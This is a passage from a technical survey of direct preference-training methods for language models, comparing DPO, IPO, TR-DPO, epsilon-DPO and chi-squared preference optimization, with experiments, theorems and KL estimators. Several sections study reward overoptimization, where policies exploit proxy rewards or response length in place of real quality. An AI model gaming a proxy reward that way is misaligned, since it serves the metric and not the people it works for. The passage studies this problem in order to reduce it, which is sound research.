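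Rafailov and colleagues suggest an untested reason. The policy's logits can be read as estimates of the reward still obtainable after each token. The value of a half-finished response is then β log E[exp(v/β)], where v is the value of continuing with a given next token and E averages over the reference model's next tokens, including those that never follow this text in the data. This value is close to the ordinary average of v at large β and to the highest v at small β. Suppose the reference model gives one token a 1% chance, the policy wrongly values it at 5, and every other token is worth 0. The value of the unfinished response is 0.09 at β = 5 and 2.7 at β = 0.5. With a small β, an error on a token outside the data can therefore distort the values of everything before it, even if the policy still ranks the recorded pairs well.

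Response length is a more concrete example of misdirected optimization. For each model, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" measured the share of variation in the log density ratio that response length alone could explain. This share was higher for smaller models and for smaller KL budgets. The paper's hypothesis is that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature associated with being preferred. Correcting the loss for length changed the curve of win rate against KL, but the decline in win rate remained and may have become worse. A small KL budget therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy's changes improve quality.

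With 256 comparisons, the sampling error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so neighboring points on a curve are often indistinguishable. GPT-4's preferences might also differ from a human reader's. More important, the experimenters set β and the length of training but didn't set the KL directly. The curves show that policies far from the reference model write worse summaries, but they don't show that the distance is the cause. For instance, if training made summaries steadily more verbose, verbosity would raise the KL and lower the quality together. The win rate also rose and fell against the forward KL, so these data don't favor one direction of KL as the better warning sign.

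They repeated part of the experiment, for DPO and SLiC only, with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and found similar trends. The evidence that IPO declines less therefore comes from one dataset and one family of models.

### New samples against recorded pairs

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether IPO does better when it trains on responses from the current policy. The offline version trains on recorded pairs of responses. The online version samples two new responses from the policy at every step, and a proxy preference model picks the winner. Only the online version therefore applies IPO's squared penalty to the policy's own responses, which are also the responses a reverse KL penalty is measured on.

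As in the 2022 study, a large "gold" model was used in place of human judges. It had 11 billion parameters and relabeled four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The proxy preference model and the policies had 770 million parameters. The proxy was trained on the same relabeled pairs as the offline policies, so the online version had no additional gold labels. Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy trained directly on the gold model's judgments.

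Win rates for both versions rose and then fell as the KL grew. At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Their advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The comparison favored the offline version in one respect, because Tang and colleagues pooled its results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths but ran the online version with one fixed setting. They did not count the extra computation that the online version needs for sampling.

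They then tested five explanations for the online advantage. The first was that online training uses a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh policy on them. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting point, data and loss are identical. Training on the same pairs in random order did little better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it nearly closed the gap with the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data don't have to match the current policy exactly.

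The second candidate explanation was poor data quality. Tang and colleagues sampled pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labeled them with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved the reference model only slightly. This contradicts the usual theory, which predicts a policy better than the one that generated the data. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response. A simpler explanation is that the loss controls only the ratio between two responses. Training the policy to favor one excellent response over another doesn't make either likely if the policy rarely generates anything like them.

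Accuracy at ranking pairs didn't explain the online policies' advantage either. The proxy preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, which agrees with the Pythia results. The online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the recorded pairs correctly less than half the time. All the policies lowered the probability of the recorded winners, and the offline ones lowered it most.

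With a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response of each pair, online training still beat offline training, except on Chat Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better at high KL. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains much of online training's advantage with the imitation loss, but not with IPO.

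Finally, Tang and colleagues tried policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. The best win rates were higher and occurred at a similar KL, although they caution that KL values measured from different reference models aren't comparable. On two of the three tasks in this comparison, larger policies made much better use of the shuffled online pairs. The shortfall from training on ordinary recorded pairs shrank more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would ever disappear.

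Offline training did benefit from data close to the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the reference model gave better results than pairs from two policies already trained for 800 and 4,000 steps, even though the gold model labeled both sets and the second set also had a clear contrast in quality. Regularly refreshing an offline dataset with new samples would therefore recover some of the online advantage.

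This is good evidence that the same loss behaves differently on new and old responses. It doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because online sampling also supplies preference labels for the policy's current responses. As in the 2022 study, the gold and proxy models may share errors.

### Letting the reference model follow the policy

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) let the reference model move during training instead of limiting drift more tightly. In the hard version of their method, the trainer copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps. In the soft version, the reference model's parameters move a fraction α of the way toward the policy's after each step. They call the method TR-DPO, for "trust region", and apply the same change to IPO and to KTO, a method that scores each response separately instead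 of in pairs.

Their argument starts from the curvature of DPO's loss, which includes the factor σ(βh)(1 − σ(βh)), where h is the gap between the two responses' log density ratios. The factor is 0.25 when the policy equals the reference model and 0.007 when βh reaches 5. They suspect that a run that has started to lower the preferred responses' probabilities then can't recover because the loss is nearly flat. Copying the policy into the reference model resets every gap to zero and restores the curvature. The argument is weaker for IPO, because part of the curvature of IPO's loss doesn't shrink as h grows.

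When the policy is repeatedly copied into the reference model, it can move further from the original model after each copy, so β limits its movement between copies but not the total distance. Copying too often made responses worse in tests of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues. GPT-4 compared 500 responses from each policy with those from the same method with a fixed reference model, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The number of copies is calculated from the dataset size, the batch size of 128 and a single pass through the data.

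| Steps between copies | Copies in the run | TR-DPO wins / losses | TR-KTO wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% / 51.0% | 2.6% / 88.0% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% / 40.0% | 30.8% / 50.2% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% / 35.0% | 33.2% / 37.6% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% / 34.2% | 40.4% / 33.6% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% / 34.6% | 11.8% / 79.0% |

The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains for TR-DPO are about two standard errors. For updates every 512 steps, another table in the paper gives 39.8% wins and 36.8% losses. Across Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, two tasks and three methods, policies trained with hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and those trained with soft updates did so in 10 of 18. The summarization results are puzzling because, at the listed batch size, one pass through that dataset takes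 about 570 steps, so a hard update every 512 steps happens only once, near the end. Either the runs were longer than listed or one late update made the difference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against KL from the original reference model. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, ratings were similar with fixed and moving reference models. At higher KL, ratings fell sooner with a fixed reference model and reached a higher peak with a moving one. In one matched pair, TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 had the same KL, but TR-DPO received better ratings and kept both preferred and rejected responses more probable. They conclude that keeping probability from shifting to unfamiliar responses matters more than making rejected responses unlikely. The moving reference model also reduced the probability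 of unseen paths for DPO and IPO in the tree of 27 paths that Rafailov's team had used.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger gains with Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions with GPT-4 as judge. When they started from a base model fine-tuned on conversations and used preference pairs written by other models, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.7% with hard updates, and from 14.4% with IPO to 29.5% with soft updates. When they started from the instruction-tuned Llama and used pairs of its own responses, the win rate rose only from 40.3% with DPO to 42.8% and 43.5% with updates. The smaller gain fits the finding that pairs close to the starting policy cause less trouble. But some of the improvement may come from tuning, because they took the figures for the fixed-reference methods from earlier work, and α = 0.8 was the best of eight values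 they tried on the same benchmark.

### Changing β for each pair

Lee and colleagues kept the reference model fixed and adjusted β during training, separately for each preference pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how a slightly different β would change the policy's log odds for the preferred response. Retraining at another β would take too much compute, so they use logits that DPO already computes. They subtract the reference model's logits from the policy's and multiply the difference by ε. Adding the result to the policy's logits approximates the policy for β/(1 + ε), and subtracting it approximates the one for β/(1 − ε). Each pair gets the smaller β if its log odds rise as β falls, and the larger β if they rise with β. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. In the main runs ε was 0.01, so β changed by at most about 1% at a time.

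For small ε, the estimated change in log odds is ε times the gap h, minus a correction for how far the policy has moved token by token along each response. Roughly, a pair gets a smaller β once the policy separates its two responses more strongly than the reference model does, and a larger β while it doesn't. This agrees with measurements by Lee and colleagues, in which the pairs that needed a larger β had smaller implicit reward margins. They describe adjusting β this way as controlling the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, however, the gradient on a pair with a gap near zero is proportional to β, so a larger β initially makes the policy learn that pair's label faster.

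The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user questions, and GPT-4 is again the judge. An earlier method, β-DPO, adjusts β using statistics of each batch.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | – |
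| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

ε-DPO leads in two columns and TR-DPO in the other. Lee and colleagues copied the competitors' figures from published reports and tuned the learning rate and ε for their own method. β-DPO follows the opposite rule and gives a larger β to pairs with a wide margin, yet it also beat DPO on the length-adjusted score. The benchmark gains therefore don't establish that either rule picks the right pairs. On the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ε-DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from DPO's 26.8% to 35.6%, but on Arena-Hard it scored 17.2% against DPO's 16.3%, and several other methods did better.

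Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues at four values of β and plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference model. PairRM, a small ranking model, determined the win rate by comparing each policy's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other two methods, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL.

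This result doesn't strictly contradict the finding by Gorbatovski and colleagues that TR-DPO beats plain DPO at equal KL. The hard version in this comparison copied the policy into the reference model every 128 steps, an interval that had only matched DPO in the earlier tests on Pythia. The soft version used the recommended α = 0.6, though, so the interval can't explain the whole result. Each method was also run with only four values of β, which leaves few points on each curve at any given KL. In both papers, the inventors of a method ran the comparison that favors it.

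Lee and colleagues also tracked the Llama model during its single pass over the data. With a larger ε, the forward KL and the AlpacaEval win rate both rose faster, although the win rate tended to be lower at the start. The preference pairs were Llama's own responses, ranked by PairRM. Data of this kind helped offline training most in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Comparing this run with the early peaks in the Pythia runs would therefore mix the effects of a larger model and of data closer to the policy.

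## Adding a chi-squared penalty to direct preference training

A trainer can adapt DPO's loss to another divergence by replacing the log density ratio, log u, with f′(u), the derivative of the function that defines that divergence. Chi-squared is an obvious candidate because limiting it also limits the average reward error. Huang and colleagues used it in a direct preference method called χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO). They proved that χPO can match any policy that the data cover well, and built an example in which DPO can't match such a policy.

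### From the log ratio to the log ratio plus the ratio

With a pure chi-squared penalty (with the ½), the implicit reward of a response would be βu plus a constant. But the chi-squared optimum sets u = 0 for all responses with sufficiently low reward, so their rewards can't be recovered from the ratio u.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives three responses equally often, with true rewards 0, 1 and 5. The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty always gives the third response, so its density ratios to the reference model are 0, 0 and 3. The loss would treat the first two responses as equally good, although labelers prefer the second to the first 73% of the time. To fit those labels, training would move some probability from the third response to the second, away from the optimal policy.

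The repair is to add a reverse KL penalty with the same β. The combined generator, ½(u − 1)² + u log u, has the slope

φ(u) = u + log u.

Because log u falls without limit as the density ratio u approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every response, and the density ratios determine the reward difference between any two responses. The u term dominates when u is large. The weight γ on the KL term can be very small, since the theoretical guarantee is the same for u + γ log u whenever 0 < γ ≤ 1.

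Training works as in DPO, with one changed line. For each recorded pair, the trainer computes the log density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, adds the ratios themselves, and minimizes

−log σ(clip[βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l)]).

The clip limits each pair's gap to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true reward. A pair therefore stops affecting training once its gap reaches 2R, so a unanimous label no longer pushes the gap toward infinity. However, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by more than 2R also stops affecting training.

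### One pair under both losses

Suppose the reference model gives one response 1% of the time and another 99% of the time, and 95% of labelers prefer the rare one. The rewards then differ by 3 points, so at β = 0.5 the slopes must differ by 6.

- Under DPO, log(u_w/u_l) = 6, and the preferred response rises from 1% to 80%.
- Under χPO, u_w − u_l + log(u_w/u_l) = 6, and it rises from 1% to 5.3%.

Both policies fit the labels exactly. The χPO policy gives the preferred response 56% of the time only when β is 0.05, and at that β the DPO policy almost always gives it.

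The two losses are much closer when the ratios are small. A small change in log u changes φ by 1 + u times as much. At the reference model u is 1, so χPO starts out like DPO with twice the β. When u is far below 1, the factor is close to 1 and the two losses nearly coincide. If u_w has fallen to 0.01 and u_l to 0.0001, the gap is 4.605β under DPO and 4.615β under χPO. DPO often makes both recorded responses less likely. The added term has almost no effect on such pairs because it restrains only responses whose probability has risen.

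### How far a response can rise

The argument that caps the density ratio u for reverse KL and chi-squared also works for the mixture, where it gives u + log u ≤ 1 + R/β. The table compares the three caps.

| R/β | Reverse KL, e^(R/β) | Chi-squared alone, 1 + R/β | χPO's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 148 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 485 million | 21 | 18.1 |
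| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 | 96.4 |

The KL cap in the last row is too loose to matter in practice, because a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴³ could still receive most of the policy's probability. Under both reverse KL and the mixture, every response keeps at least e^(−R/β) of its reference probability.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Concentrability, C, is the average density ratio u over a policy's own responses. Averaging over the policy is the same as averaging over the reference model with weights u, so C is the reference model's average of u². Since u averages 1 under the reference model, C is one plus the variance of u, which is the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½. The reference model itself has C = 1. A policy that keeps only the reference model's best 1% of responses has C = 100, and a policy that always gives one response of reference probability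 p has C = 1/p.

Suppose we fit a reward to comparisons of the reference model's responses, and its typical error on such responses is ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a policy's responses is at most ε√C, so a policy that the reference model's responses cover poorly can look much better than it is.

A learner that simply trusts the fitted reward may choose the worst-covered policy available, so its guarantee depends on the largest C among all policies it could learn. Researchers call this all-policy concentrability. Under a single-policy guarantee, which is much stronger, the learner will do about as well as a good policy if the data cover that policy, however badly they cover the others.

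Learners usually get single-policy guarantees through pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of options that the data barely cover. A chi-squared penalty does this automatically. With the factor of ½, the penalty is β(C − 1)/2, and the possible error, ε√C, exceeds βC/2 by at most ε²/(2β) for any C. Reverse KL gives no such bound. If a policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, the possible error is 1,000ε but the KL penalty is only 13.8β.

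### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues assumes that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a true reward between 0 and R, and that the trainer finds the exact minimum of the loss. It needs two further assumptions:

- Realizability. The network can represent the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
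- Bounded implicit rewards. For every policy the network can represent, the values of βφ(u) for two responses to the same prompt differ by at most some V, which is at least R.

Let J be the average true reward, n the number of pairs and |Π| the number of policies the network can represent. With high probability, the trained policy π̂ falls short of any target policy π* by at most a constant times

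V e^(2R) √(C log|Π| / n) + βC + V² e^(4R) log|Π| / (βn),

where C is the concentrability of the target. The first term is unavoidable statistical error. The second is the cost of a penalty that holds the policy back from the target, and the third is the cost of overoptimization, which grows as β shrinks. With the best β for a given target, the whole bound shrinks to the size of the first term. Halving the shortfall then takes four times as many comparisons, and aiming for the best 1% of responses instead of the best 10% takes ten times as many.

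The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for all targets at once, but the rate then depends on C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also show that if the policies come from a class of bounded reward functions, some β gives the √C rate for all targets at once, but they don't know how to find that β from data.

The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. When one response is far better than another, labelers nearly always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether the gap is 8 points or 10. The number of comparisons the theorem requires is proportional to e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1, about 160,000 for R = 3 and 490 million for R = 5. Huang and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees of this kind have such a factor. The theorem is therefore useful for comparing methods but not for deciding how much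 data to collect.

They describe χPO as "provably robust to overoptimization", meaning that the trained policy is nearly as good as any well-covered policy. The reference model is one such policy, so with enough data training can't leave the model much worse than it started. Quality can still fall during training, because the theorem describes the minimum of the loss and not the path to it. The theorem treats the true reward as whatever reward the labelers' choices follow, so the guarantee doesn't correct their systematic mistakes. It also doesn't cover preference pairs that other models wrote.

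χPO relies heavily on the assumption of bounded implicit rewards, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the recorded pairs. In the earlier example, y₁ and y₂ have two contradictory labels, y₃ has none, and the reference model gives each response a third of the time. Every policy that gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability also minimizes the χPO loss, including policies that nearly always give y₃. At β = 1 and V = 2, the assumption excludes any policy that gives y₃ more than about 57% of the time. If y₃ had a reference probability of one in a million, the assumption would limit its probability to about 2.2 in a million.

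Developers still have to enforce that bound. In theory, requiring it doesn't exclude the optimal policy, which satisfies it with V = 2R, and Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control V in practice. But the clip in the loss applies only to recorded pairs, so the trained network could still break the bound on responses outside those pairs.

### The example that defeats DPO

Huang and colleagues built a small problem to show the difference between the two losses. For a single prompt, the reference model gives a safe response half the time and a poor one almost half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of recorded pairs. The safe response has a true reward of ½ and the poor one 0. The learner knows that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

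In about 13.5% of datasets, neither rare response appears. (The paper's proof counts one response per pair instead of two, but its lower limit of 6% still holds.) The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Because the learner can't reliably beat the safe response here, the fair test is whether its policy does about as well as always giving the safe response, for which C is only 2.

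The table shows the shortfall from ½ when the learner has picked the wrong rare response and n is 10,000.

| β | DPO shortfall | χPO shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.0012 |
| 0.04 | 0.482 | 0.0003 |
| 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

At small β, DPO gives the worthless rare response almost every time, while χPO gives it less than 1% of the time. At large β, both policies stay too close to the reference model and keep giving the poor response, and χPO does worse because its penalty is stronger. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response when β is small, even though that response won its comparisons.

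This example alone doesn't show that every β fails for DPO, because at β = 1/log n, which is 0.109 here, DPO's shortfall is only about 1/√n. The stronger claim relies on a second construction in an appendix, which adds an equally common prompt where the safe response is better than the others by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.038 for n = 10,000. Learning such a small difference requires a small β, but DPO does badly on the first prompt when β is small. If β is below 1/(2 log n), the average shortfall is at least 1/16. If β is larger, the safe response gets at most two thirds of the probability on the new prompt, and the average shortfall is at least 0.0063.

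That second figure shrinks only like 1/log n. It is still 0.0021 with a trillion pairs, whereas χPO's bound shrinks like 1/√n and would be 10,000 times smaller. Even so, DPO's guaranteed loss is under one percent of the reward range at every realistic n. The argument also depends on the learner breaking the tie the wrong way.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Several teams had already tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. The term is αβ times the average of log π over responses sampled from the reference model. Up to a constant, it is a forward KL penalty.

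The theory behind it starts from a game in which the learner chooses the policy that does best against the worst reward function compatible with the data. This game gives a single-policy guarantee but is hard to run on a language model. Swapping the order of the two players turns it into the sum of DPO and the supervised term. The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. The class of reward functions that a neural network can represent is not convex in general.

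Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt construction to show what goes wrong without the chi-squared penalty. The two possible policies are mirror images, each favoring a different rare response. The reference model gives both rare responses equally often, so the supervised term has the same value for both policies and can't distinguish between them, whatever its weight α. The shortfalls with this term are the same as for plain DPO.

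A convex reward class would avoid this failure because it would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses a score of ½, the same as the safe one. The sum of the DPO and supervised losses is lower for this average than for either original function, and with it neither rare response gains probability relative to the safe one. The failure is a worst case with only two candidate rewards, so it disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that a supervised term is useless in practice.

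### Preferences without a reward

The Bradley–Terry formula can't describe circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When preferences have no underlying reward, a common goal is to find the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to find such a policy. They give two problems whose minimax winners both have a density ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and any amount of data, on at least one of the two problems the algorithm produces a policy that some challenger beats at least 53% of the time on average.

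An invented example shows why. The reference model writes responses A and B equally often, and people like them equally. A third response, C, which the reference model never writes, always beats one of them and loses to the other 75% of the time. No challenger beats a policy that always gives the response that usually beats C, but the data compare only A with B, so a learner can't tell which response that is. The safest choice is to give all three responses equally often, and even then some challenger wins 58% of the time. To know that a policy is unbeaten, a learner also needs data on its challengers.

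The iterative version of χPO needs this additional coverage. It first fits a model that predicts which of two responses is preferred, then repeatedly updates the policy against its previous version, using the mixed penalty. Its guarantee is good if, for any policy, the data cover at least one challenger to it that is nearly the strongest.

### The summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarization data, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on summaries. GPT-4o judged the final policies against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three random seeds, with standard errors.

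| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a smaller β. In a two-pass run, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, as in the earlier Pythia experiments. χPO kept improving and leveled off in the second pass, and it stayed much closer to the reference model in reverse KL.

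A comparison at equal β favors χPO because its penalty at a given β is stronger from the start. That can't explain the whole result, since χPO at β = 0.005 won 51.6% of comparisons after four passes, while DPO at ten times that β won 38.0%. The table doesn't show that χPO's best policy is better than DPO's best, because DPO might match χPO's 56.5% with early stopping or other values of β. In these runs, χPO's main benefit is that it allows more error in choosing β and the length of training.

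χPO also declined, from 56.5% to 48.0% over four passes at β = 0.05, so it reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the table covers only a factor of ten. They call these evaluations preliminary, and they used one dataset and a model size that overoptimizes especially easily.

Wu and colleagues found an advantage for a mixed penalty over reverse KL in simulations, but those simulations don't test χPO either, because they gave the chi-squared part twice the weight and let the learner collect new labels as it went.

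### KL with a pessimistic reward estimate

Several later analyses prove strong guarantees for KL penalties, which seems to conflict with the case for χPO. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with single-policy coverage, a learner with a KL penalty can come within ε of its goal using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε. The number in χPO's theorem is proportional to 1/ε², which is 100 times larger at ε = 0.01, ignoring the other terms.

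Huang and colleagues, however, measure true reward, while Zhao and colleagues measure the penalized objective, which is true reward minus β times the KL, and compare the learner with the best policy for that objective. Small reward errors barely lower this objective. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the learner overrates one by 0.1. At β = 1 the policy gives that response 52.5% of the time, and the penalized objective falls by only 0.00125. Halving the error cuts this loss to a quarter. Four times as much data halves a typical error, so the loss shrinks like 1/n, where n is the amount of data.

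Besides using a KL penalty, their method subtracts a margin from each estimated reward before computing the policy, so that the estimate is almost certainly below the true value. The rewards here lie between 0 and 1. In the version that *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyzes, with one prompt, ten possible responses and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.49 for a response seen 100 times and 0.049 for one seen 10,000 times. Overrating a response does more harm than underrating it, because the policy gives an overrated response more probability and an underrated one less. Without the margin, earlier proofs of the fast rate needed data that covered every policy.

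Dropping the margin weakens the guarantee even on the penalized objective. Ji and colleagues list an earlier result without pessimism whose bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This factor also caps the density ratio of a KL-penalized policy when rewards range from 0 to 1. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in tasks with H successive decisions. The bound for its method without pessimism contains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), about 10¹³ for five decisions at β = 1, and adding pessimism removes it.

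These results therefore don't contradict the claim that DPO fails. In the four-response example with a small β, the KL optimum for the true reward nearly always gives the good rare response. Its density ratio is close to 2n, so the fast-rate theorem gives no guarantee for it with only n pairs. But the example doesn't show that KL itself is at fault. χPO relies on the divergence to prevent the failure, but pessimism about the reward can prevent it too. A learner that applied the margin would give both unseen responses the lowest estimates, and a KL penalty with a small β would then leave the policy on the safe response.

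Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient under KL. They need neither pessimism nor any coverage condition for chi-squared and other divergences whose generator is strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises everywhere at no less than some fixed rate. In their simulations with two possible responses, the shortfall depended on coverage under KL but not under chi-squared. Part of this advantage arises because each learner is measured against the best policy under its own penalty, and the chi-squared optimum is itself close to the reference model.

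KL loses its fast rate when the developer cares only about true reward. Suppose the target always gives a response that the reference model gives once in a million times. The KL penalty for this target is 13.8β, so β must be about ε/13.8 or less to come within ε of the target's true reward. A bound proportional to 1/(βε) then becomes proportional to 1/ε². Liu (2026) proves a matching result in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* for tasks with many decisions, in which the learner can sample any situation at will. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/(ε · max(ε, β)), so KL speeds up learning only when the required accuracy ε is smaller than β. Ji and colleagues find the same two regimes for recorded data. With one prompt, ten responses, a highest density ratio of 10 and 10,000 samples, the shortfall is of order 0.01 at β = 1 and of order 0.1 when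 β is 0.1 or less, ignoring constants and logarithms.

For a language model, the remaining difference is mostly practical. Computing the margins in these proofs requires knowing how uncertain the reward is for every possible response. Zhao and colleagues point to approximations for neural networks, but Huang and colleagues consider the margins impossible to compute faithfully for large language models. χPO needs only the density ratio, which DPO already computes for the recorded pairs.

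## Estimating, tuning and comparing the penalties in practice

In reinforcement learning, unlike in χPO, the policy generates new responses at every step, and the trainer has to estimate the penalty from those samples.

### Estimates from samples

The average of log u over the samples is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL and needs only log-probabilities from the two models. But when the models are close, the positive and negative log ratios nearly cancel, so the average is noisy. John Schulman's 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes two less noisy estimates. The last column of the table assumes that the log ratios of single tokens are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the KL 0.005 nats per token.

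| Estimate for one sample | Average over the policy's samples | Standard deviation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| log u | The KL exactly | 0.1 |
| ½(log u)² | Close to the KL if the models are close | 0.007 |
| log u + 1/u − 1 | The KL exactly | 0.007 |

The last estimate works because 1/u averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, so adding 1/u − 1 leaves the average unchanged. When u is near 1, the added term is close to −log u and cancels most of the noise in log u. To measure the KL within 10%, the trainer would need about 40,000 tokens with log u and about 200 with either of the other estimates.

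Laidlaw and colleagues write chi-squared in a matching form, as the average of u + 1/u − 2 over the policy's samples. This equals χ² because u averages 1 + χ² over those samples and 1/u averages 1. In the toy case where the policy raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, u is 100 for a tenth of the samples and 0.901 for the rest. The formula gives 98.01 for the first group and 0.011 for the second, and their weighted average is 9.81, the same as the direct calculation.

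Measuring a penalty and training against it usually require different quantities for each response. The gradient of an f-divergence is the average of f′(u)∇log π over the policy's samples, so the trainer should subtract βf′(u) from each response's reward. For reverse KL, this is β log u plus a constant that has no effect, so the same log ratio can be used for both measurement and training. For chi-squared, it is 2β(u − 1). Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of chi-squared in their simulators, so by the chain rule the amount subtracted is βu/√χ², up to a constant.

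Some trainers instead put an estimate of the reverse KL directly into the loss and differentiate it with the samples held fixed. This gives the reverse KL gradient for ½(log u)², but not for log u + 1/u − 1, which GRPO used in its original 2024 form. The derivative of that second estimate is (1 − 1/u)∇log π, and its average at each token is the gradient of the forward KL. The two gradients almost agree near the reference model. But for a token that has become 100 times more likely, the factor on ∇log π is 4.6 under reverse KL and only 0.99 under this method. A run configured to use reverse KL can therefore penalize overrepresented tokens as weakly as forward KL does.

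### Why long responses defeat chi-squared

Suppose the log ratio averages 0.1 per token. Over 200 tokens that is 20 nats, or a density ratio u of about 485 million. If the log ratios of responses are Gaussian with a mean of 20, their variance must be 40 for 1/u to average 1. The trainer can then estimate the KL to within about 0.2 nats from 1,000 sampled responses.

The chi-squared divergence of the same policy is about e⁴⁰, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷. Half of it comes from responses with a log ratio above 60, which the policy writes about once in eight billion samples. A batch of 1,000 responses would typically give an estimate several hundred times too small, and most of that estimate would come from one response. The gradient has the same problem, since one response would receive nearly all of the penalty. (The estimate log u + 1/u − 1 also breaks down for whole responses this far away. Nearly every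 sample has 1/u close to zero, so the average comes out near 19 nats instead of 20.)

The difficulty depends on the total drift rather than the response length. At 2 nats of drift, under the same Gaussian assumption, chi-squared is about 54, and 2.3% of the responses account for half of it. A batch of 1,000 would contain about 23 such responses, enough for a rough estimate.

### Per-token and clipped versions

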